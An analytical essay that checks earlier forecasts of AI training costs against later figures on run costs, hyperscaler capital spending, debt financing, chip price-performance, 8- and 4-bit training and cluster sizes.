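The table gives three amounts for each year. The run cost covers one final training run and is listed under the year the run ended. Capital expenditure covers all the long-lived assets that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle acquired, including Amazon's warehouses. OpenAI's spending covers all the computing power it used for research, training and customers.

| Year | Costliest known training run | Capital expenditure of the largest technology companies | OpenAI's compute spending |
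|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $1.5 million (AlphaGo Zero, from 2017) | – | – |
| 2019 | no new record | – | – |
| 2020 | no new record | $94 billion (without Oracle) | – |
| 2021 | between $1.5 million and $3.3 million | – | – |
| 2022 | $40 million (GPT-4) | $162 billion | – |
| 2023 | no new record | about $150 billion (extrapolated) | about $2 billion (extrapolated) |
| 2024 | about $390 million (GPT-4.5) | $251 billion (without Oracle) | $6.8 billion |
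| 2025 | $490 million (Grok 4) | $448 billion | about $17 billion |
| 2026 | no new record known | about $750 billion (planned) | about $50 billion (committed) |

The run costs before GPT-4 come from Cottier's 2023 study. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. These ranges imply a cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion, with a geometric midpoint of $390 million. Rental prices are higher than amortised costs, so this figure is not strictly comparable with GPT-4's. The estimate for Grok 4 also implies about $2 per chip-hour, close to the going rental rate.

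The capital expenditure figure for 2020 comes from one chart on the site Voronoi, and the figures for 2022 and 2025 come from another. The 2024 figure comes from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, which also counts equipment the companies acquired through finance leases. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* reports that this spending has grown 70 per cent a year since GPT-4 came out, and the 2023 figure is worked back from 2025 at that rate.

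The five companies spent $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up from $140.6 billion in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026) reports that the companies expect to spend about $750 billion over the year, which would require an average of nearly $200 billion in each remaining quarter.

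OpenAI's total for 2024 is about $5 billion for research and development plus $1.8 billion for inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) says OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, which implies about $17 billion for 2025. The 2023 figure assumes the threefold annual growth that Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports.

These columns overlap, so adding them would count some money twice. OpenAI rents nearly all its chips from cloud companies, including Microsoft and Oracle, and its payments help cover what they spent building data centres. The columns also differ greatly. For every dollar that Grok 4's training run cost, OpenAI spent about $35 on compute in 2025 and the five companies spent about $900 on long-lived assets.

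Since 2024, the cost of the largest known training run has risen by only about a quarter, while OpenAI's compute spending has risen about sevenfold and capital expenditure about threefold. If the cost of the largest run had grown from Grok 4's at Epoch AI's trend rate of 3.5-fold a year, it would have reached $2.6 billion by November 2026, but no run that expensive is publicly known.

### Research budgets and company cash

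Carey's $20 billion ceiling has held, but he based it on the annual research budgets of companies like Amazon and Google, and most of the money for AI came from outside those budgets.

Data centres and chips are long-lived assets, and large technology companies were already buying a lot of them. The five companies' average capital expenditure was $32 billion in 2022, more than Carey's ceiling, and about $90 billion in 2025. They could also afford to spend more. In 2021 the companies in the S&P 500 index of large American firms held cash worth 3.3 times their annual capital expenditure, according to S&P Global (2026). That was three times the ratio at the height of the dot-com boom.

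Companies then spent a growing share of their income on construction. According to an Epoch AI analysis reported by The Decoder, the five companies' capital expenditure has grown about 70 per cent a year and their operating cash flow about 23 per cent. Capital expenditure as a share of cash flow has therefore grown about 40 per cent a year (1.7 ÷ 1.23 ≈ 1.4).

Scenarica's *The Crossover* reports that the companies have historically invested an average of about 40 per cent of their income, and that UBS expects the share to reach nearly 100 per cent in 2026. A forecaster who assumed a constant 40 per cent would have missed a 2.5-fold increase in spending, even with a perfect forecast of income.

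### Models that earn revenue

Carey compared the largest AI experiments with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. A government paid for each project once, for reasons other than profit, so it makes sense to estimate the most it would have been willing to spend. An AI company, by contrast, sells access to its models, and if one model sells well, investors will pay more for the next.

If the ceiling can rise, Carey's formula needs another term:

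years left = headroom ÷ (yearly growth of run cost − yearly growth of ceiling)

Carey's $20 billion ceiling is about 41 times Grok 4's $490 million cost. If run costs rise 3.5-fold a year and the ceiling stays fixed, costs will reach it in about three years. If the ceiling triples each year, costs will take about 24 years to reach it. If the ceiling rises faster than costs, they will never reach it.

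No company's revenue can triple every year for 24 years, but the forecasts for 2024 and 2025 covered a much shorter period. At the start of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning revenue at a rate of $2.1 billion a year. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that this rate rose to $6.5 billion by the start of 2025, $30 billion by the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August 2026. Revenue therefore grew about as fast as run costs in 2024 and faster in 2025.

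That revenue did not cover the companies' costs. OpenAI took in about $3.7 billion in 2024 and spent nearly twice that on compute alone. Anthropic's "optimistic" projections for 2025 showed a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to Epoch AI. Investors covered the difference because they expected much higher revenue later. Such expectations can change faster than a research budget, so a limit on investment that depends on them can rise or fall quickly.

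### Other uses for the same chips

A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI. If the full cost is assigned to one model, its training run is well above Carey's ceiling. But counting only the value the site loses in three months brings the cost of the run down to about $3 billion. This assumes the site loses about 8 per cent of its value in that time, based on the rate Cottier and colleagues use for hardware. Buildings lose value more slowly than chips, so $3 billion is probably too high.

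In 2018, OpenAI described the largest runs by the purchase price of their hardware. Carey based his starting cost partly on rental prices, which already spread the cost of a chip over many jobs. But his comparison with Apollo still encouraged readers to think that a single run must justify the full cost of its equipment. Cottier and colleagues find that hardware costs 10 to 100 times as much to buy as to use for one run.

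Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Together, these could have supplied the 246 million chip-hours of Grok 4's training run in six days. OpenAI used roughly half of its compute that year for research and development and the other half for serving customers.

Even within research and development, final training runs account for a small share of compute spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put it at 9.6 per cent for OpenAI in 2024. They calculated shares of 22.6 per cent for MiniMax and 12.3 per cent for Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and models that the companies never released. Final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations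 than of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

Growing sales make large clusters easier to afford, but they don't necessarily lead to larger training runs. Once a company owns or rents the chips, the main drawback of a bigger run is that other research and customers have to wait. A company with growing sales therefore has more money for training, but also a stronger reason to use its chips for something else.

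### Competitors and lenders

Carey asked what one company would pay for one experiment, but did not consider what would happen if a rival paid more. By the end of 2025, five developers had large amounts of compute.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
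| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Even the smallest of the five companies had more than a third as much as the largest. In such a market, a company that stops expanding saves money but may lose customers to the others. scenarica argues that the technology companies keep borrowing because they would lose more by stopping than by continuing. This is plausible, but the figures can't prove it, because five companies responding separately to the same demand would also have expanded together.

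Competition also affects how developers use their chips. OpenAI hurried GPT-5 out instead of taking time for a larger training run, but its research and development spending was still on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

Most of the early forecasts also assumed that a developer would pay for computing power from its own budget. An exception was Cotra, who allowed for a large company borrowing against its market value. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic later obtained far more computing power than it could have bought with its own money. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Lenders have since committed nearly that much.

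About $34.5 billion of the debt is for Google's TPUs. Anthropic agreed to lease the equipment for five years from a company set up for this one transaction. That company borrows the money, buys the chips and uses Anthropic's payments to repay its lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the company can sell or lease the chips to someone else. Broadcom, which helps supply the chips, has promised to cover certain losses on $30 billion of the debt.

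Broadcom's guarantee lowered the interest rate on most of the loan. Lenders charge 5.75 per cent on the largest guaranteed part, compared with 8.5 per cent on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee. That $4.5 billion is also repaid last, so the guarantee accounts for only part of the difference in rates.

Another $15.2 billion pays for data centres at five sites. Fluidstack, a cloud provider that leases the space for Anthropic, will pay rent to the companies that own them. Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack fails to pay. Anthropic therefore needed only to persuade lenders that it could keep up its payments, and suppliers that would profit from the project helped it do so.

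Large technology companies use similar arrangements. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, describes them in *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*. A separate company borrows to build the data centre, while the technology company typically takes a minority stake and commits to a long lease. Most of the debt stays off the technology company's balance sheet, so its reported borrowing understates what it has promised to pay.

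Borrowing explains much more of the spending in 2025 and 2026 than in the first two years after ChatGPT. The five companies issued an average of $28 billion of US corporate bonds a year from 2020 to 2024, according to Bank of America figures that scenarica cites. They issued $121 billion in 2025. By early June 2026, Axios reports, they had raised $255 billion that year from bonds and new shares, more than twice as much as in all of 2025. Forecasters in 2022 could therefore have predicted 2024 much better without foreseeing this debt, mainly by expecting companies to spend more of the cash they already had.

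### How much of the increase ChatGPT caused

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 three months before it released ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's success can't explain why GPT-4's training run cost about 12 times as much as any published one. OpenAI and its backers accepted that increase before they knew how many people would use a chatbot.

ChatGPT's effect on total capital expenditure is also less clear than it appears. According to Voronoi, capital expenditure by Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta rose from $23.8 billion in 2015 to $94.2 billion in 2020, or 32 per cent a year. Extending that growth rate beyond 2020 gives a prediction based only on spending before ChatGPT's release.

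| Year | Four companies, at 32% growth from 2020 | Reported or planned spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $283 billion | $224–251 billion |
| 2025 | $373 billion | about $410–416 billion |
| 2026 | $491 billion | about $725 billion |

Voronoi gives the lower figure for 2024 and Platformonomics the higher, partly because they count leases differently. Silicon Canals gives the 2026 plans and the lower figure for 2025. On any of these counts, spending was below the old trend in 2024 and only about 10 per cent above it in 2025. The 2026 plans are nearly 50 per cent above it. The boom in total spending up to 2025 therefore did not require faster growth than these companies had already sustained, though in 2020 it was reasonable to expect that growth of 32 per cent would slow.

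ChatGPT's influence is clearer in what companies bought. In 2023 the computing power the industry added each quarter grew about sixfold a year, while the five companies' total capital expenditure seems to have been flat. Some of the money for AI chips must therefore have come from other buyers or from cuts to other purchases. Epoch AI links the surge in chips to both ChatGPT and GPT-4. It also estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so most sites planned in response to the new demand would have opened in 2025 or later.

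The effects of ChatGPT and GPT-4 are hard to separate. GPT-4 came out less than four months after ChatGPT and might have created much of the demand by itself. OpenAI would have had it ready even if ChatGPT had failed. The 70 per cent growth rate for capital expenditure cannot be used to separate the two effects, because Epoch AI calculates it from the second quarter of 2023, after both releases.

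Those who forecast a stall can fairly argue that spending might have levelled off without this sudden demand. The record for published runs had barely risen from 2017 to 2021, technology companies were cutting costs in 2022, and the developers' later losses show how much they depended on investors' hopes. If the largest run had kept costing $40 million after GPT-4, cheaper computation alone would have increased training compute about 1.5-fold a year. The largest run by July 2025 would then have used about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly a seventh of what Grok 4 used, and Carey's suggestion that growth would fall back to something like Moore's law would have looked right.

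This defence works for a forecaster who predicted that spending would slow unless AI found a large market. It doesn't help Pesenti, who said that nobody could afford a training run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, or the forecasters in the 2022 tournament, whose ranges were too narrow to allow for a product that sold unusually well.

### Forecasts that were too high

Dario Amodei, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2018 analysis of compute and now runs Anthropic, made the opposite error. According to Cottier and colleagues, he said in 2024 that developers were likely to spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year and up to $10 billion within the next two years.

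His forecast for 2024 was probably about twice too high. GPT-4.5 cost about $390 million and Grok 3 perhaps $450 million, though the estimate for GPT-4.5 is so uncertain that it could have cost $1 billion. A simple extrapolation would still have been more accurate. Applying the historical growth rate in Cottier and colleagues' data, 2.4-fold a year, to GPT-4's cost gives a little over $300 million for the largest run at the end of 2024.

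The $10 billion forecast was off by much more. The most expensive known training run is still Grok 4's, which cost about $500 million. If outsiders' guesses about the compute used for Anthropic's Mythos 5 are correct, its training cost more, about $1.3 billion at Grok 4's cost per operation.

Amodei's figures look much more accurate as forecasts of what clusters would cost to buy. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion. But Cottier and colleagues took his $1 billion to mean the amortised cost of a training run. If so, he overestimated how much of the new money would go into a single model.

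In the same year, Epoch AI's Jaime Sevilla projected from past costs that the hardware cost of training the most expensive model would reach $140 billion by 2030. He called this "a naive extrapolation", and Fortune (2024), which published it, stressed how wide the range of possible outcomes was. To reach $140 billion by the start of 2030, costs would have to rise 3.5-fold every year from Grok 4's level. This matches Epoch AI's trend rate, but the highest known cost has not risen since July 2025.

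Money is no longer the obvious obstacle to a $10 billion training run, which would take a fifth of the compute budget OpenAI has committed for 2026. But OpenAI would have to change how it divides that budget. If it spends half on research and development, as in 2025, and a tenth of that half on final training runs, as in 2024, its final runs in 2026 will cost about $2.5 billion in total.

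## How the assumptions about chips, precision and clusters fared

Lohn and Musser's Georgetown forecast used a 2021 cloud price of $450 per petaFLOP/s-day. At that price, training Grok 4 would have cost about $2.6 billion. Epoch AI estimates that it cost $490 million. Bigger budgets explain most of the growth in training compute, but each dollar also bought about five times as much compute as the 2021 price implied.

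The Georgetown forecast was pessimistic about hardware. Lohn and Musser thought that a dollar bought little more computation than it had a few years earlier, that developers had almost exhausted the savings from less precise numbers, and that traffic between chips would make much larger models very hard to train. The trend of compute doubling every 3.4 months would have ended even if they had been wrong on every point, but these assumptions matter much more for the slower growth that followed.

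### One training run at two prices

Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. At the 2021 price, the calculation is:

5 × 10^26 ÷ (8.64 × 10^19) ≈ 5.8 million petaFLOP/s-days

5.8 million × $450 ≈ $2.6 billion

The $450 bought 57 hours on one of Google's TPU v3 systems, at about $8 an hour. Lohn and Musser assumed that the system ran at its advertised maximum of about 4.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s throughout. Epoch AI started from an estimated 246 million H100-hours and a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour. Its figures imply that each H100 averaged 5.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so an hour on an H100 cost about a quarter as much as an hour on the TPU system and provided a third more computation.

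The two totals also measure different things. One is the list price of renting 2021 hardware at full utilisation, and the other is the 2025 market price of the chip-hours that xAI probably used. At a more realistic utilisation of 40 per cent, the 2021 price would have been $6.5 billion, 13 times Epoch AI's estimate. Some of that gap probably comes from the difference between list and market prices, so it overstates how much the chips improved.

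Epoch AI also estimated the cost by adding the value the chips lost during the run to the cost of electricity, and again got $490 million. The run used about 310 gigawatt-hours, which would cost roughly $39 million at the midpoint of Epoch's assumed power prices. Both methods start from the same estimate of 246 million chip-hours, so their agreement does not test that number. Epoch inferred it largely from xAI's public statements, which Epoch describes as often vague.

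### What a dollar of chips buys

As evidence that the price of computation had stagnated, Lohn and Musser compared two Nvidia chips on Google's cloud. The A100 of 2020 advertised 19.5 teraFLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic and cost $2.94 an hour. The V100 of 2017 advertised between 14 and 16.4 teraFLOP/s and cost $2.48 an hour. They put the gain in computation per dollar at 5 per cent, though the V100's advertised range implies a gain of anywhere from almost nothing to 18 per cent.

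The comparison was accurate, but it measured the wrong kind of arithmetic, because developers were already training large models in 16 bits, as Lohn and Musser noted of GPT-3. They also wrote that Nvidia's newest chips trained models two to three times as fast as those of 2017. The newer chips cost 19 per cent more to rent, so a dollar bought 1.7 to 2.5 times as much training. Lohn and Musser left this gain out of their price trend because they thought it came from a technique that could yield little further improvement.

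Charts of 32-bit speed are still common. One example is Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), which includes a warning that AI training typically uses faster, less precise calculations.

To compare chips across precisions, Epoch AI multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that does twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones gets the same score at both precisions. On this measure, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 per cent more performance each year since 2023, with a 90 per cent interval of 36 to 66 per cent.

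Price-performance grew only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, because buyers spent most of their money on H100s, whose price fell from $30,000 in 2023 to just $26,000 in 2025. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell. Someone who measured the trend in mid-2024 would have agreed with Lohn and Musser that prices were stuck, and would have badly underestimated the next year's growth.

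The average over the longer record is about the same. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and performs about 200 times as well. That is a 37-fold gain per dollar in nine years, or again 49 per cent a year. At that rate the price of computation falls tenfold in just under six years, which is between the 4 and 12 years Carey used as his two cases in 2018. Epoch AI's 2022 projection gave 12 years a weight of 75 per cent, which was too pessimistic.

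A measure of chip performance that accounts for precision can still include gains available only at certain precisions. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) lists the speeds of two Blackwell chips, each relative to its own speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Both run twice as fast in 8 bits. In 4 bits, the GB200 runs four times as fast and the GB300 six times. If Epoch AI's score uses each chip's best format, much of the GB300's lead over the GB200 comes from 4-bit arithmetic, and a developer who trains in 8 bits would not get that part of the lead.

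Estimates of growth in speed per chip, which ignore price, also depend on the number format. Rahman finds in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that 16-bit speed has risen 36 per cent a year. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) covers only Nvidia's data-centre chips and finds faster growth, with speed doubling every 1.43 years in 16-bit arithmetic and every 1.67 years in 32-bit. In 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists use for simulations, speed took between 2.05 and 3.79 years to double.

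| What the measure counts | Period | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit speed per dollar, V100 to A100 | 2017–2020 | 1.02x |
| Training speed per dollar, V100 to A100 | 2017–2020 | 1.2x to 1.4x |
| 64-bit speed per Nvidia chip | to 2025 | 1.2x to 1.4x |
| 32-bit speed per Nvidia chip | to 2025 | 1.5x |
| 16-bit speed per Nvidia chip | to 2025 | 1.6x |
| Performance per dollar, adjusted for precision | 2023–2025 | 1.5x |

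Lohn and Musser's rate is by far the lowest here. Computation was still getting cheaper according to all the others.

### Fewer bits for each number

Lohn and Musser thought that cuts in precision were "quickly reaching practical limitations". Developers have since halved precision twice, from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4, although so far only medium-sized public runs have used 4 bits.

A floating-point number works like scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, some bits hold an exponent that sets the size, and the rest hold the digits. The usual formats for training are:

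| Format | Sign, exponent and digit bits | Speed in matrix arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 1, 8, 23 | – |
| 16-bit (BF16) | 1, 8, 7 | over 8x the 32-bit speed on an A100 |
| 8-bit (E4M3) | 1, 4, 3 | 2x the 16-bit speed on Blackwell |
| 4-bit (E2M1) | 1, 2, 1 | 2x to 3x the 8-bit speed on Blackwell |

The first gain is so large because 16-bit training also uses tensor cores, circuits that only multiply small matrices. The Georgetown report's figures show this gain. Lohn and Musser gave the A100 19.5 teraFLOP/s when they discussed prices, but 163 when they estimated the computing capacity of the world's chips. The larger figure came from engineers who measured the chip during language model training.

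Shorter numbers need smaller circuits, so a chip can fit more circuits. They also take less time to fetch from memory, which has become more important as arithmetic speed has grown faster than memory bandwidth. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* finds that memory bandwidth has doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. If both kept growing at their measured rates for a decade, the ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth would grow about 16-fold. Halving the bits in each number doubles how many numbers the same bandwidth can deliver.

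Training tolerates low-precision numbers because each step already relies on a noisy estimate, made from a small sample of the data, of how to adjust the model. Rounding adds a little more noise, most of which cancels out over many steps. It causes problems when the errors are all in the same direction, or when an adjustment is so small that rounding erases it. Developers therefore keep a master copy of the model in 32 bits and add the adjustments there, but use shorter numbers for the multiplications, which take most of the time.

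#### Training in 8 bits

Lohn and Musser's claim looked reasonable for almost three years. Nvidia's software had supported 8-bit training for some time, but according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), no open-source large model had been trained this way before DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. Closed developers may have used 8-bit training earlier without disclosing it.

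When training V3, DeepSeek did most of the matrix multiplication in 8 bits and kept a few sensitive operations in higher precision, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The engineers gave each small group of numbers its own scale, so that one very large value would not cause the rest to be rounded to zero. They also moved running totals into 32-bit arithmetic at short intervals, because the H100 generation's 8-bit circuits add with too little precision. In tests on two smaller models, the error stayed within 0.25 per cent of 16-bit training, according to *DeepSeek* (2025), a survey of the company's methods.

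*To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) is less optimistic. A version revised after DeepSeek-V3 came out argues that DeepSeek would not have needed to write its own low-level code if earlier 8-bit methods had been stable enough to save money. It also warns that a new method may work only for the designs and settings people test it on. I think the paper is right about the years before 2024. This means Lohn and Musser had identified a real engineering difficulty but mistaken it for a limit.

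#### Training in 4 bits

A 4-bit number can take only 15 different values: zero, and plus or minus 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Nvidia's NVFP4 format makes this usable by giving every block of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale, which raises storage to about 4.5 bits per number. If the largest number in a block is 12, a scale of 2 lets the chip store 12 as 6 and 1 as 0.5, and recover both exactly. But 0.3 becomes 0.15, which rounds to zero.

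Nvidia's researchers used several tricks to limit the damage. Before some of the multiplications, they mixed the numbers in each group together to spread any unusually large value across the group. They also rounded the corrections up or down at random, so that a value of 2.2 becomes 2 four times in five and 3 one time in five, which still averages 2.2. Training failed when they put every linear layer in 4 bits, so they kept about 16 per cent of those layers in 16 bits.

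Nvidia tested 4-bit training on a 12-billion-parameter model, using 10 trillion tokens, and compared it with a copy trained in 8 bits. The 4-bit model's loss (its average prediction error) was less than 1 per cent worse for most of the run and slightly over 1.5 per cent worse at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58 per cent and the 8-bit model 62.62 per cent. The 4-bit model did worse at writing code, scoring 56.7 per cent against 59.5, but Nvidia suspects this gap is noise in the tests.

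Nvidia then trained full-scale products in 4-bit precision. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter model trained on 25 trillion tokens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model trained on 20 trillion tokens, with 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for each token. The Ultra run took about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP by the operation count (6 × 55 billion × 20 trillion). It is the largest 4-bit run Nvidia knows of, and it used about a third of GPT-4's training compute, or a seventy-fifth of Grok 4's.

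Nvidia took three saved versions of Ultra from different points in the run, continued training each in 16 bits for 74 billion tokens, and found an average gap in loss below 0.4 per cent. This is a reasonable substitute for training a second Ultra entirely in 16 bits, which nobody did, but it can't show what such a run would have produced. When the main run became unstable, switching to 16 bits did not fix it, so low precision was probably not sustaining the instability.

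Others have been more cautious. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek used 4 bits only after pretraining, and converted the 4-bit weights to 8 bits for the training arithmetic. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, an October 2026 comparison of methods, does not establish whether its findings hold for larger production runs. Nvidia sells the chips that make 4-bit arithmetic fast, so it has an interest in 4-bit training succeeding.

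The gain for a whole run is also smaller than the gain in peak speed. If 15 per cent of the arithmetic stays in 16 bits and the rest runs four times as fast in 4 bits, the run takes 0.15 + 0.85/4, or 36 per cent, of the original time, which makes it 2.8 times as fast. The same calculation for 8 bits gives 1.7, so moving from 8 bits to 4 would make training about 1.6 times as fast.

The 2022 claim was wrong, but it gets closer to the truth each time the number of bits is halved, because a 2-bit number can take at most four values. Between now and 2030, developers' gains from lower precision will have to come mainly from using 4 bits in the largest runs, and they can make that gain only once.

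### Spreading one model over many chips

The way developers divide the work among chips affects how much the traffic between them slows a training run. Large runs combine the three methods that Megatron-Turing used.

In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model, and the groups average their corrections after every step so the copies stay identical. Tensor parallelism splits single layers across chips, which must then exchange results at every layer, so developers usually keep it within one server, where the connections are fastest. Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers on different servers, each of which passes its results to the next.

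A pipeline needs less communication but wastes time while it fills and empties. If it has *p* stages and each batch of examples comes in *m* pieces, then in the simplest arrangement the idle share is:

idle share = (p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1)

Longer pipelines need bigger batches to limit the time chips sit idle. Megatron-Turing's pipeline had 35 stages, so its chips would have been idle 49 per cent of the time if each batch were split into 35 pieces, but only 9 per cent with 350 pieces.

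The number of chips in a run is the product of the three kinds of split. At Megatron-Turing's 280 chips per copy, a developer could use 100,000 chips by making about 350 copies, without dividing the model further. With a good averaging method, the traffic for each chip hardly grows as the number of copies rises. More copies require a larger batch at every step, however, and beyond some size extra examples teach the model little. The experts whom Lohn and Musser cited may have been right that splitting a transformer ever more finely has a limit, but developers could also use more chips by adding copies.

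Clusters grew about as fast as that suggests.

| Run | Year | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Google's NASv3 | 2016 | 800 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 2021 | up to 4,480 |
| GPT-4 | 2022 | 10,000 to 25,000 (outside guesses) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 16,384 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2024 | 40,000 to 100,000 (estimate) |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | about 100,000 |

Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* gives the counts for NASv3 and Meta's Llama, and the range for GPT-4.5 comes from Epoch AI. NASv3 was a search for network designs in which each chip worked on separate candidates, so it was much easier to spread across chips than the training of one large model. From Megatron-Turing to Grok 3, the number of chips rose about 22-fold in 40 months, or 2.5-fold a year, and each chip was also faster. Some developers have trained models across more than one site. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling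 may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports that GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were each trained across several clusters.

If traffic between chips had severely slowed these runs, utilisation should have fallen as the clusters grew. Epoch AI finds that it rose slightly, about 1.1-fold a year (90 per cent interval 1.0 to 1.2). The rise may not be real, because only 22 models had usable figures and Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* gives a normal range of 20 to 70 per cent. But a steep fall would probably still have shown up.

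Grok 4's implied average of 5.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip is 57 per cent of the H100's 16-bit peak, which Epoch AI gives as 9.89 × 10^14. That would be very high for such a large training run. If xAI trained the model in 8-bit precision, the average would be only 29 per cent of the chip's 8-bit peak. Both percentages are uncertain because the compute and the chip-hours are estimates.

Communication does eventually limit the size of training runs. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* puts the limit at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP for a three-month run on present technology, which is 40 times Grok 4's compute.

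### Longer runs and the sources of growth

Most of the early forecasts ignored the length of training runs or treated it as fixed, but runs could be made much longer. Patterson and colleagues calculated that GPT-3's training took about 15 days, and Epoch AI estimates 90 to 165 days for GPT-4.5.

The length of training runs for the largest language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, which expects it to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. Longer runs are an easy way to get more compute because they need no extra chips, but they delay the finished model.

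Epoch AI has measured how much each factor contributed to compute growth among the ten largest models at each date since 2018. The number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, run length 1.53-fold and speed per chip 1.41-fold. Multiplied together, these give 3.6-fold growth a year, while measured compute grew 4.2-fold. The figures differ because Epoch AI doesn't know all three quantities for every model.

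One way to divide the fivefold growth of language models since 2020 among run length, speed and the number of chips is to scale the three rates so that their shares stay the same. Another is to use the newer figure of 1.4 for run length, keep 1.41 for speed and attribute the rest to the number of chips.

| Factor | Measured growth since 2018 | Share of growth | Fivefold growth, same shares | Fivefold growth, run length at 1.4x |
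|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 41% | 1.9x | 2.5x |
| Length of run | 1.53x | 33% | 1.7x | 1.4x |
| Speed per chip | 1.41x | 27% | 1.5x | 1.4x |

The shares use logarithms because the factors multiply. Epoch AI's usual statement that longer runs supplied a third of the growth matches the 2018 data. With the newer figure for run length, longer runs account for about a fifth of fivefold growth, and the number of chips accounts for well over half. Epoch AI also finds that chips contribute more among the five largest models than among the ten largest. If the share from longer runs is a fifth, growth would slow from fivefold to about 3.6-fold once runs stopped getting longer. With a share of a third, it would slow to about threefold.

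Comparing GPT-3 with Grok 4 gives a rougher check. Training Grok 4 took about 1,600 times as much compute. It used about 69 times as many chip-hours (246 million against 3.6 million), and each chip-hour did about 23 times as much work. Better performance per chip-hour therefore accounted for over two-fifths of the growth. This is more than Epoch AI's average because it includes better utilisation and perhaps lower precision as well as faster chips. A forecaster who expected a chip-hour in 2025 to do no more work than one in 2020 would have estimated that training Grok 4 required 5.7 billion chip-hours, which would cost over $11 billion at $2 each.

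### The forecast that GPUs would reach a physical limit

In Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu predicted that graphics chips would stop getting faster between 2027 and 2035. They expected speeds to level off at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, about 5 to 50 times the speed of the A100.

The forecast was based on data on 1,948 GPUs from 2006 to 2021. Transistor size and the number of cores, the units that calculate in parallel, explained almost all the progress in performance. The forecast extended both trends until each reached a limit. Transistors can't shrink below roughly 0.7 to 3 nanometres, because at the small end they would be about the size of a silicon atom. After that, designers could still fit in more cores by using fewer transistors for each, until a core became too simple to work well. In 1,000 simulations, the median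 date was 2030 for the limit on transistor size and 2033 for the limit on cores.

It is too early to judge the dates that Hobbhahn and Besiroglu forecast. An industry roadmap they cite expects transistor shrinking to level off around 2028, so their view was not unusual. They may even have been optimistic, since they assumed that transistors would shrink at the historical pace until the limit was reached.

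It is unclear how much the forecast matters for AI training, because it leaves out tensor cores, which do nearly all the computation in a large training run. The H100 already reaches almost 10^15 FLOP/s on its tensor cores at 16-bit precision. This does not refute the forecast, but it shows how much useful speed can differ from the quantity Hobbhahn and Besiroglu chose. They also left out chips that stack circuits in layers.

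The forecast's estimate of the final price, 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP per dollar if a chip lasts three years, seems to be a mistake. At the predicted speeds, a whole chip would perform roughly that many FLOP in three years. If the chip cost $10,000, the price would be 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP per dollar. Grok 4's training run already achieved about 10^18, helped by the faster number formats that the forecast excludes.

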